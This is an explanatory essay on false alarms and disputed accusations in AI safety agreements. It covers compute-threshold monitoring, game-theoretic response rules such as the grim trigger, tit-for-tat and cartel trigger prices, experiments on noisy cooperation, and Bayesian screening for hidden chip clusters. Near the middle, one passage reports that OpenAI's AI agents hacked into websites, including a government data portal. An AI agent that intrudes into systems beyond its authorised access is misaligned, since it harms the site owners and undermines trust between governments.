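# False Alarms, Ambiguous Evidence and Disputed Accusations in AI Safety Agreements

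## What a false alarm is and which AI agreements it could affect

AI safety agreements are commitments by states or companies to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence, or to tell one another what they are developing. As with arms-control treaties, a party that keeps its promise wants to know whether the others are keeping theirs, and it usually has to judge from indirect evidence such as satellite pictures, electricity use, records of chip sales or the word of an insider. A false alarm is evidence that points to a violation when the accused party was complying.

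Many proposals to limit AI rely on measuring the computation used in training. Developers train a large AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a developer must declare a training run or may not carry it out. Thresholds appeal to people who design agreements because a big run needs thousands of expensive chips, which gives outsiders something to look for. But the same chips are also used for inference, which means running a finished model for its users, and it can be hard to tell the two uses apart from outside the building.

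### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, two parties, A and B, have agreed to declare each of their training runs above a compute threshold before it starts. Some months later, A's monitoring flags one of B's sites, where electricity use has risen steeply and stayed high day and night, as it would during a large training run. B has declared nothing. B denies any violation and says the chips there are serving customers of a model it finished long ago, but A cannot see inside the site to check.

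A and B may be states or companies, which mostly affects what each can find out and do. A state can monitor remotely with its own satellites and signals interception, known as national technical means. A company would more likely hear of the run from a former employee or a supplier, or infer it from a sudden improvement in B's products. A state that feels cheated can impose sanctions or export controls, while a company can sue, complain to a regulator or drop its own restraint.

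The case borrows from a real draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations) and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, while smaller runs would need no permission. Some existing models exceeded the proposed limit. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000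 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites). Any of these can mislead. For example, a chip that failed and was scrapped without paperwork looks the same in a ledger as a hidden one. A and B have a lighter duty than the draft would impose, since they need only declare large runs, but A's evidence would come from the same kinds of source.

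### The two errors of monitoring

Monitoring can raise a false alarm by flagging a party that complied, or miss a violation by failing to flag a party that cheated. A false alarm may wreck an agreement that everyone was keeping, while a missed violation lets the cheater get ahead as the others restrain themselves for nothing.

Why can A not simply reduce both? Suppose it condenses everything it observes about a site into one suspicion score and sounds the alarm when the score exceeds a level *t*. Compliant sites do not all score the same, because one has an old cooling system and another had a busy month. Say that their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and that sites hiding a run average 70 with the same spread. Two probabilities describe how well the alarm works:

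- false-alarm rate = P(score > *t*, given that the site complies)
- missed-violation rate = P(score ≤ *t*, given that the site hides a run)

With these made-up figures the rates come out as follows.

| Instrument | Alarm level *t* | Compliant sites flagged | Hidden runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (spread of 10) | 50 | 50% | 2% |
| Original (spread of 10) | 60 | 16% | 16% |
| Original (spread of 10) | 70 | 2% | 50% |
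| Better (spread of 5) | 60 | 2% | 2% |

Raising *t* reduces alarms at compliant and cheating sites alike, so the false-alarm rate falls and the missed-violation rate rises. Lowering it does the reverse. This trade-off exists whenever some innocent sites score higher than some guilty ones, even if the scores don't follow a bell curve. A can reduce both errors by gathering better evidence, perhaps from a power meter inside the building or an inspector. In the last row of the table, a better instrument halves the spread and both rates drop to about 2 per cent.

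The 16 per cent is the share of innocent sites that A flags. The share of A's alarms that are false is a different figure, which also depends on how common violations are. The table also assumes that B does not try to avoid detection. A party that means to cheat will try to look ordinary, perhaps by spreading the work over several sites. This lowers its score towards the innocent average and makes the missed-violation rate higher than the instrument's makers promised.

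### Four situations behind the same accusation

When A accuses B and B denies it, at least four different things may be going on.

B may have told the truth. In that case, the site was serving customers, demand had jumped, and A mistook inference for training. This is a false alarm in the strict sense. More evidence would help, and B would have good reason to supply it unless it would also expose trade secrets or military work.

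Or B did train a model, but A cannot prove it. The power readings also fit B's story about customers, or A's best evidence comes from a source inside B whom it dare not reveal. B then has plausible deniability, because nobody can rule out its innocent explanation with the evidence that others can show. This is the most awkward of the four cases for A, because at the moment of the alarm it looks the same as the false alarm, with the same signal and the same denial. A's own analysts may disagree about which case it is.

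In an honest dispute about the text, the parties agree on what happened but not on how the agreement applies to it. For example, B may have trained a model in three stages, each below the threshold, and counted three runs, while A adds the stages together and counts one. Or B may have trained a finished model further, and the agreement does not make clear whether the earlier computation counts. An inspection cannot settle such disputes. The parties need an interpretation of the text, which will also bind them in later cases.

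Finally, A may be accusing B in bad faith. A knows that B probably complied, or does not much care whether it did, and wants either a pretext for a run of its own or an inspection that would let its engineers look around B's data centre. An accuser in bad faith will rarely invent a signal, because it is easier to overstate a weak but real one. So an innocent B faces uncertainty like A's, since it cannot easily tell whether A is mistaken or lying.

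Outsiders are worse placed to judge a disputed accusation than either party to it. The United States accuses China of breaking a commitment to ease supplies of rare earths to American companies, while China has extended its suspension of some restrictions on those exports, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. The public record does not show whether this is a breach, a disagreement about how much easing China promised, or a bargaining move before the two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

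### What agreements exist in late 2026

No binding international agreement caps AI training. What exists is a patchwork, and the possible accuser differs from one piece to the next.

The oldest commitments are the companies' own. Several leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they promise to apply as their models grow more capable. Companies can also revise these frameworks themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it held a significant lead over its competitors. This promise depends on what the company believes about its rivals, so a mistaken belief could lead the company to abandon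 it, even though the rivals never signed anything.

Laws go further, within their own territory. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks. Of the rules now in force, this one comes close to the duty that A and B have accepted. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. But a false alarm under a law is less likely to bring the rule down, because the accused developer faces a regulator and then a court, not an equal that can respond to the suspected breach by committing one of its own.

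On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

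The United States and China have little more than a dialogue on AI. Officials held its first session in September 2026, within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House promised another session by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Analysts valued the new working groups, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

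The US-China dialogue on AI made little progress in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads it for the American side, had raised expectations on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him describing its purpose as to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two governments had so far agreed only "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other of AI incidents, and that its scope remained unclear. This is, if anything, weaker than the September announcement. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips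 through data centres abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full the joint declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on the day of the meeting. Its four points cover the United Nations, petroleum, international courts and nuclear weapons, and none concerns AI.

The Shenzhen talks did produce one substantive understanding, but only a spoken one. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that both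 still have to decide which operations count and how much human participation is enough. With no text to consult, the two sides could honestly disagree about what the understanding means, and if one suspected the other of breaking it, they would have no agreed way to check.

After the meeting, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work together on reasonable ones, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The next session of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話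 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but neither government appears to have published a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

There is therefore no treaty today that a false alarm about a secret training run could break, but such an alarm could still release a company from a promise that depends on its rivals, or damage a dialogue that has barely begun. False alarms could also arise from the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack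 was under way. The false alarm in such a case would be the belief that a government had ordered a real intrusion.

### From alarm to collapse

The fear about agreements like the one between A and B is that a single mistake could make them collapse in four steps. A's monitoring raises an alarm. B denies the violation, and A does not believe the denial. A retaliates, perhaps by starting a large undeclared run. B, which may have complied all along, then retaliates against a real violation, and both sides stop declaring anything.

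Each step is a claim about how the parties behave, and each could be wrong. A might have set its alarm so that it rarely sounds without cause. B might back its denial with evidence A can check. A might wait until it knows more, or retaliate only for a fixed time. And B might tolerate a mistaken punishment for a while if it expected A to return to the agreement.

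## Fixing the response before the first alarm

Suppose that A's alarm was false and that B, which complied throughout, has denied any violation. The agreement's future now depends on each party's response rule, meaning what it has committed to do after an apparent violation and for how long. If a party improvises instead, its rival cannot predict the consequences of cheating, and a government in the middle of a scandal may retaliate more harshly than it would have chosen to when calmer.

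Game theorists study response rules using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, cooperating can earn more, because the other player can respond to a defection in later rounds. For A and B, a round can represent a quarter of a year. Cooperating then means declaring every large training run, and defecting means carrying out an undeclared one.

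### Retaliation without end

The harshest response rule, which game theorists call the grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other side appears to defect and then never cooperate again. If both players could see each other's moves perfectly, the rule would do no harm, because the threat would deter both from defecting and neither would have to carry it out.

If the agreed response to any alarm is to end the agreement, false alarms can end it even when both sides comply. Suppose A's monitoring flags a compliant B in 5 per cent of quarters. The agreement then lasts 1/0.05 = 20 quarters on average, and the chance that it reaches five years is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. If B monitors A with the same instrument and the two sets of false alarms are independent, the agreement reaches five years only if neither side raises a false alarm in 20 quarters. The chance of that is 0.95^40, or 13 per cent,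 and the average life drops to about ten quarters.

Under a grim trigger, a more accurate instrument only delays the end of the agreement. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per quarter on each side, the agreement has a 67 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 45 per cent chance of lasting ten. A also has no way to resume the agreement if it learns a month later that the alarm was false.

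### Tit-for-tat and its echo

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The rule has a good reputation because its punishment is short and proportionate to the offence. But a single mistake can set off a long run of punishment.

In the first quarter both parties declare their runs, but A gets a false alarm. In the second quarter A retaliates with an undeclared run while B goes on declaring. In the third, B retaliates for A's undeclared run, while A goes back to declaring because it saw B comply in the second. In the fourth, A retaliates for what B did in the third, and so on. Each party collects 5 points in one quarter and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5 instead of 3.

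This continues until somebody makes another mistake. If the party whose turn it is to retaliate overlooks the other's last violation, both are back to cooperating. If the party whose turn it is to comply sees a violation that did not happen, both defect, and they go on defecting until a further mistake brings back the alternation. When false alarms and missed violations are equally common, the two ways out of the alternation are equally likely. In the long run the parties spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection:

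0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25

Two players who tossed a coin in every round would do just as well. Rarer errors delay the fall to the long-run average but don't raise that average. With a 5 per cent error rate in each direction, the expected payoff falls to 2.37 after five years.

The figure of 2.25 is also too high for an alarm that seldom misses a violation. Under tit-for-tat, only a missed violation ends a feud. If A and B had false alarms but never missed a real violation, they would eventually both defect and keep defecting, scoring 1 point each.

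### How much a party can afford to forgive

The obvious fix is to leave some apparent violations unpunished. Under generous tit-for-tat, a player always cooperates after the other has cooperated, and cooperates with probability *g* after the other has defected. A higher *g* ends feuds sooner, but if *g* is too high, the other player gains by cheating.

To find the limit, suppose B considers defecting for one quarter and then returning to compliance. It earns 5 in the quarter when it cheats. In the next quarter A forgives with probability *g*, in which case B earns 3, or else retaliates, in which case B earns 0. Over the two quarters B expects 5 + 3*g*. Complying in both would have brought 6. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

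5 + 3*g* ≤ 6, which means *g* ≤ 1/3.

B could also cheat in every quarter. It would then average 5*g* + 1 × (1 − *g*) = 1 + 4*g*, which stays below 3 as long as *g* is under a half. This limit is looser than one third, so one third is still the highest *g* that A can choose without giving B a reason to cheat.

The calculation assumes that B cares as much about the next quarter as the present one and that A's alarm is nearly always right. If B values a point next quarter at 0.9 of a point now, the ceiling on forgiveness falls to 26 per cent, and if B values it at two thirds of a point, A can forgive nothing. Errors also lower the ceiling, because A sometimes misses cheating and sometimes punishes an honest B. With 5 per cent errors in each direction and a B that does not discount the future, the ceiling is about 27 per cent. Two parties who forgive at that rate average 2.88 points, compared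 with 2.25 under plain tit-for-tat.

A government would find it awkward to announce that it forgives at random, and B could time its cheating to a fixed pattern, such as ignoring every third alarm. A could instead answer every alarm with a measure that hurts B about two thirds as much as full retaliation would. In the example, B then gets 1 point rather than 0 in the quarter after it cheats, so it gets 6 points over the two quarters whether it cheats or complies.

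Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn. Suppose one of B's teams, unaware of the duty to declare, starts a large run. A retaliates in the next quarter, B keeps complying because it knows it was at fault, and both cooperate again the quarter after that. Because of the accident, each earns 5 points over two quarters instead of 6.

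But this depends on the party at fault knowing that it is at fault. After a false alarm, B has nothing to be contrite about, and A does not know that it has made a mistake. B sees A's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. A sees this as a new offence, and the two start alternating retaliation, as under plain tit-for-tat. Contrition can only help if A discovers in time that its alarm was false and then does not respond to B's countermeasure.

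### Punishing when nobody has cheated

The best-known analysis of agreements under unreliable monitoring is about price-fixing. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains how a cartel can hold together when its members cannot see how much the others are selling. The firms agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and sees the market price, but the price also depends on demand, which fluctuates and which nobody observes. A low price may therefore mean that a firm has secretly overproduced, or it may mean that demand was weak.

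The firms settle on a trigger price in advance. As long as the market price stays at or above it, each firm produces the restricted amount. When the price falls below it, they all switch to the output they would produce without a cartel (the Cournot output) for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to prices in the meantime. Then they restrict output again until the price next falls below the trigger.

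For each firm, the value of belonging to such a cartel is

V = N/(1 − β) + (C − N)/(1 − β + (β − β^T) × q)

C is the firm's profit per period when the cartel is working, and N is its profit under normal competition. β is the weight the firm puts on the next period compared with this one, and q is the probability that the price falls below the trigger even though everyone has complied. The punishment lasts T − 1 periods. The term N/(1 − β) is what the firm would earn if there were never a cartel. The rest is the gain from collusion, which shrinks as false alarms become more frequent or punishments get longer.

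A firm that overproduces a little earns more now but raises the chance of a low price, which triggers a punishment. If the extra profit is no greater than the expected loss from the extra risk, nobody overproduces and the cartel holds. All the firms in the model can work this out, so whenever a low price triggers a punishment, they know that weak demand caused a false alarm and that nobody cheated.

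The firms still carry out the punishment, for two reasons. If they ignored low prices whenever they were sure no one had cheated, overproducing would no longer carry any risk, so each firm would start doing it. Their confidence in one another depends on the punishment. And once the others have gone back to normal competition, a firm that kept restricting its output would only lose by it. Both reasons are a problem for A and B. A may be nearly certain that B complied because B had too much to lose by cheating, but if A ignores every alarm on those grounds, B will soon be able to cheat without risk.

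The formula leaves out the temptation to renegotiate. After a false alarm, A and B would both be better off if they agreed to skip the punishment that time. But if each expects that they will always agree to skip it, the threat of punishment won't deter either of them. This is a strong reason to settle the response before the first alarm and make it hard to renegotiate afterwards, at least unless new evidence turns up.

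### Trigger level and length of punishment

The parties choose how bad the evidence must look before they respond and how long the response lasts. A's original instrument, on which compliant sites average 50 and hidden runs average 70, can show how these choices interact. For simplicity, only B's sites are monitored, and both parties see the result. After an alarm, they suspend the agreement for a fixed number of quarters, during which each party earns 1 point per quarter, and then resume it. B values a point next quarter at 0.9 of a point now. A secret run still earns B 5 points in the quarter when it cheats.

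| Alarm level | False alarms per quarter | Secret runs flagged | Shortest suspension that deters B | Share of time in suspension if B complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 98% | None is long enough | – |
| 60 | 16% | 84% | 3 quarters | 32% |
| 70 | 2% | 50% | 3 quarters | 6% |
| 80 | 0.13% | 16% | 12 quarters | 2% |
| 90 | 0.003% | 2% | None is long enough | – |

At level 50, even a permanent suspension fails to deter B, although the alarm catches almost every secret run. A compliant B expects a false alarm every other quarter, which would soon end the agreement anyway, so B loses little by cheating. At level 90, the agreement is worth a lot to B, but B almost never gets caught. Between these levels, a less sensitive alarm requires a longer suspension to deter B, but the agreement is suspended less of the time because the alarm sounds less often.

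*green porter model and aps1986* (yyasuda, 2010) reproduces the economist David Pearce's explanation for this. Punishing mildly over a wide range of bad signals is generally less efficient than punishing severely only after very bad ones, because a wide range distinguishes poorly between good and bad behaviour, and only a very bad signal is strong evidence.

For an AI agreement I would not push this as far as the table allows. The rows depend on A knowing how hidden runs score. If B could disguise its run so that the average score was 65, no suspension would be long enough to deter it at level 80, but a suspension of six quarters would still deter it at level 70. A rule that relies on rare, severe punishment can therefore fail when the other side is trying to look innocent.

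Green and Porter add in a footnote that members of the best cartel give up a little profit in normal times so that they need fewer and shorter punishments. Similarly, A and B might set their compute threshold somewhat higher than either would like. A party that is allowed to do more openly gains less by secretly exceeding the threshold, so a shorter suspension is enough to deter it.

### The railway cartel

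Green and Porter believed that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model quite well. The railways had a cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, which fixed freight rates when no federal antitrust law forbade it. Prices were high for long stretches, dropped sharply for a while and then recovered. Green and Porter interpreted such episodes as the way the cartel held together, whereas historians had tended to see them as a cartel falling apart and starting again.

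The paper's example uses numbers close to those Porter estimated for the railways in a separate study. In any normal week the chance of a price low enough to start a price war is 2.5 per cent, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel would therefore have about one price war a year and spend roughly a fifth of its time punishing.

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) summarises later work, which gave a more mixed picture. Earlier estimates had put the cartel's behaviour closer to ordinary competition than to monopoly. Glenn Ellison reanalysed the same data in 1994 and found the behaviour much closer to monopoly, so the cartel was more effective than people had thought. He also identified several factors that made a price war significantly more likely, which fits the idea of a trigger. But the punishment he estimated was too weak to deter cheating,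 and he found evidence of secret price cuts, whereas in the model nobody cheats.

So some of the railways' alarms were probably true. The record is still useful to A and B because it shows that rivals can break off cooperation repeatedly over several years and resume it each time. It does not show that the railways followed the model's rule in doing so, or that punishment kept them honest.

### What people do in the laboratory

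Nobody can observe a government's response rule directly, and a cartel keeps its rule secret. Experimenters, however, can set the error rate and watch what people do.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight on average. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's, so a player who saw a defection could not tell whether the partner had meant it. After every round there was a seven in eight chance of another, so players had about eight rounds with each partner, and nobody met the same partner twice. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

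When the benefit was only 3, cooperation could not be an equilibrium, meaning that in any pair of cooperative strategies at least one player would gain by deviating. Players cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds in that treatment, and in 49 to 61 per cent in the three treatments with larger benefits.

Players were slow to punish. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they kept cooperating in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds after a partner's first defection, against 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Few used plain tit-for-tat in the more cooperative treatments. A common choice was tit-for-two-tats, where a player retaliates only after two defections in a row.

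Lenient play also earned more points. For the treatment with the largest benefit, the researchers simulated what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies people had actually used. Tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points, slightly more than tit-for-tat at 29.0 and far more than the grim trigger at 24.0 and constant defection at 21.0. A 2016 project by Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment, and FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as successful.

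The researchers themselves point out that tit-for-two-tats can be exploited, since a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating never gets punished. Defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used, yet nobody seems to have played it. The intelligence service of a large state has years to look for such a strategy, which students may not find in a 90-minute session.

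Aoyagi and Fréchette tested a set-up closer to the cartel model, with 240 students at Ohio State University. Mutual cooperation brought each player 25 points and mutual defection 16. If only one player defected, the defector got 28 and the other got 15. Players never saw each other's moves. After each round, both saw the same number, which included random noise and averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had. The game continued after each round with a probability of 0.9. Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the amount of noise and calculated the highest payoff that a symmetric equilibrium could sustain. On the scale below, 0 means constant mutual defection and 1 means constant mutual cooperation.

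| Treatment | Highest payoff in theory | Payoff that players reached |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0.845 |
| Low noise | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| Medium noise | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High noise | 0 | 0.467 |
| New partner every round | 0 | 0.418 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0.270 |

Payoffs fell steadily as the signal got worse, but more slowly than the theory predicted. At medium noise, random error typically moved the signal by several points, while a single defection moved it by only two. Players still got more than two thirds of the way to full cooperation. In most treatments, behavior fitted a simple rule in which players cooperated if the last signal was above some level and defected if it was below. They did not punish each other for older signals, and they returned to cooperation as soon as the signal recovered.

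In these games both players saw the same signal. In practice, A's evidence about B is usually secret, which should make cooperation harder because B can't tell whether A's alarm has sounded. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, noisy public and noisy private information and found that people sustained cooperation in all three. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient when the information was noisy.

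### When punishing costs extra

In all these games, a player punishes by ceasing to cooperate. States and companies can also pay to hurt a suspected cheat, for example with sanctions that damage their own trade. Economists study this with public goods games. Each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a common pool, which the experimenters enlarge and share out equally. Each member earns the most by keeping the money. After each round, members can spend some of their earnings to reduce somebody else's. When everyone can see who contributed, this option raises contributions, and over enough rounds it leaves the group richer.

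Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner repeated the game with a 10 per cent chance that a member who had contributed would appear to the others as a free rider. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012) reports that with perfect information, stronger punishment always meant higher earnings after costs. When contributors could be misidentified, the relationship was U-shaped. Groups with an ordinary punishment option earned significantly less than groups with none, even in the long run. Groups with a very severe option earned about the same as groups with none, because losses from punishment offset their gains from better cooperation.

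The finding matches that of *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010), in which people remained very willing to punish even when they had uncertain information about what others had contributed. With that noise, the chance to punish did not make groups better off. *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2019) summarizes the earlier evidence as showing that imperfect information leads people to punish the wrong targets more often, which makes punishment less effective.

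Players thus hold back from defecting after one bad signal but are quite ready to fine somebody because of one. The games differ in many ways, so I would be careful with the comparison. One plausible reason for the difference is that a player in a two-person game has a valuable relationship with the partner to protect, while a member of a group can vent anger at one person and still benefit from the pool.

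It also matters who decides on the punishment. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) found that groups cooperated more and earned more when punishment required a majority vote than when each member could punish alone, even with noisy information. The evidence for giving the power to a single authority is less clear. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016) reports that at intermediate noise, members who could punish each other got into escalating rounds of punishment, which kept cooperation going for longer but badly hurt efficiency. They also often punished people who had cooperated. A central authority avoided that but did not raise cooperation. A coalition of many states could require a vote before any member retaliates, but A and B are only two, so they have no majority to appeal to.

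### From cartels and students to AI rivals

Whatever two parties have agreed on, if their monitoring is fallible, a policy of permanent retaliation makes it likely that a false alarm will eventually end the agreement. If they instead answer each violation in kind, one mistake can set off repeated rounds of retaliation. Both are reasons to write into the response a date for returning to compliance. Russia, for instance, set no such date when it suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023.

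The cartel model also suggests a way to prevent the echo rather than forgive it. Under tit-for-tat, a feud continues because each retaliation counts as a new offence. The firms in the model avoid this by stopping and resuming cooperation together, under a rule they accepted beforehand. If the agreement between A and B allows a suspension of, say, three quarters after an alarm of a certain strength, A's suspension is not a violation and B has no reason to retaliate.

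Waiting for a second alarm, as many of the Harvard players did, adds little if both alarms have the same cause. With an alarm level of 70, the chance of two false alarms in a row is about one in 2,000 if the alarms are independent. But if B's site looked suspicious because its customers had become busier, they will probably be just as busy next quarter. Waiting works better when the second piece of evidence comes from a different kind of source. It also risks missing a real violation, because a secret run that lasts two quarters has only a one in four chance of setting off the alarm in both.

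The weakest part of the comparison is the assumption that every round is like the last. A firm that cheats a cartel makes some extra money for a few weeks. A party that completes a secret training run may keep the advantage, which in the worst case could be so large that the party no longer cares whether the other side cooperates. Even modest changes in the payoffs matter. If cheating brought 6 points for a quarter instead of 5, the most that A could safely forgive would drop from one third to zero. With the alarm level at 70, even a permanent suspension deters only a one-off gain of up to about 7 points. For larger gains, no response rule of this kind works, and the parties would need monitoring that detects a run before it finishes.

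The punishment can also be irreversible. If A responds to a false alarm by training a large model of its own, the agreement can resume after three quarters, but the model will still exist. B would then have a real grievance and a capability gap to close. A suspension is temporary only if the parties can restore what they suspend, such as exchanges of information or deliveries of chips.

Green and Porter acknowledged that their conditions were restrictive, and AI fits some better than others. The signal is imperfect, as they assumed. But they assumed an industry that stays the same over time, so that firms know what to expect from one another, whereas the value of a large training run may change within months. They also assumed that everyone observes the signal. If only A sees the alarm and the rule lets it suspend the agreement in response, A could also suspend in bad faith, and B could not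 tell the difference. The parties could avoid this by basing any suspension on evidence that both can see, such as readings from a shared meter, and using secret intelligence to prompt questions rather than retaliation.

Finally, the players in these experiments could not talk, and the Harvard students took 1.3 seconds on average to make a decision. A can spend weeks asking B for an explanation before responding, as real cartels such as the Sugar Institute, a group of American refiners, sometimes did. These discussions let the parties rule out some false alarms before the response rule applies.

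## Setting the alarm: how many false positives to accept

The response rules in the previous section took the alarm's error rates as given. In practice A has to choose them and judge how strongly an alarm indicates a violation. Both are harder when violations are rare, because most alarms can then be false even if the instrument classifies nearly every site correctly.

### One hidden cluster among a thousand sites

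In the invented case, suppose A now looks beyond the site whose power use jumped. B has 1,000 sites that draw enough electricity to house a large cluster of AI chips, and exactly one contains a cluster that B has hidden. A screens them all from a distance, using satellite pictures and electricity data. The screen flags a hidden cluster 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other sites.

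Of the 999 innocent sites, the screen flags about 50. It also flags the hidden cluster, with a probability of 0.95. The chance that any one flagged site is the hidden cluster is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95) = 1.9%.

If A accused B over a flagged site picked at random, it would be wrong 98 times in 100. The screen has still done useful work, since it has cut 1,000 sites to about 51 and the hidden cluster is very probably among them. It has made each flagged site 19 times as suspect as before. This is the likelihood ratio, 95 per cent divided by 5 per cent, and it enters the general rule:

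odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Here the odds before the evidence were 1 to 999, and the flag raises them to 19 to 999.

The chance that a flagged site hides a cluster depends heavily on the base rate. If ten of the 1,000 sites hid clusters instead of one, the chance would be 16 per cent. If A thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that B had hidden a single cluster, the figure would drop to 0.9 per cent. A doctor who screens for a disease can look up how common it is, but there are no statistics on how often states hide AI clusters. Two analysts who agree on the flag and the error rates may in good faith reach very different conclusions because one trusts B more. It helps to report the likelihood ratio separately, because both parties can test the instrument and agree on the ratio, while the base rate is a matter of opinion about B.

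### Adding a second and a third test

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 survey of verification methods, suggests first using satellite images and public information to identify suspect sites, then sending inspectors to check them. The cheap tests go first because the first round must cover everything, leaving only the suspect sites for the expensive inspections.

Suppose A's second test catches 90 per cent of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent sites. A applies it only to the 51 or so sites on its list. If the two tests' errors are independent, about one innocent site fails both, and a site that fails both has a 46 per cent chance of being the hidden cluster. If the site also fails a third test with the same error rates, the chance rises to 97 per cent.

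| Tests the site has failed | Innocent sites left | Chance that the hidden cluster is still on the list | Chance that a listed site is the hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 100% | 0.1% |
| First | 50 | 95% | 1.9% |
| First and second | 1 | 86% | 46% |
| All three | 0.02 | 77% | 97% |

The third column shows what A gives up to get the fourth. If A suspects only sites that fail every test, it has a 23 per cent chance of clearing the guilty one. It could instead suspect any site that fails at least two of the three. It would then catch the hidden cluster 98 per cent of the time, but it would also suspect two or three innocent sites, so each suspect would have only a 29 per cent chance of being guilty. A would also have to run the second test at all 1,000 sites instead of 51, and the third at the 68 or so where the first two disagreed. Running the second test at every site is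 hardly possible if it needs access to the building.

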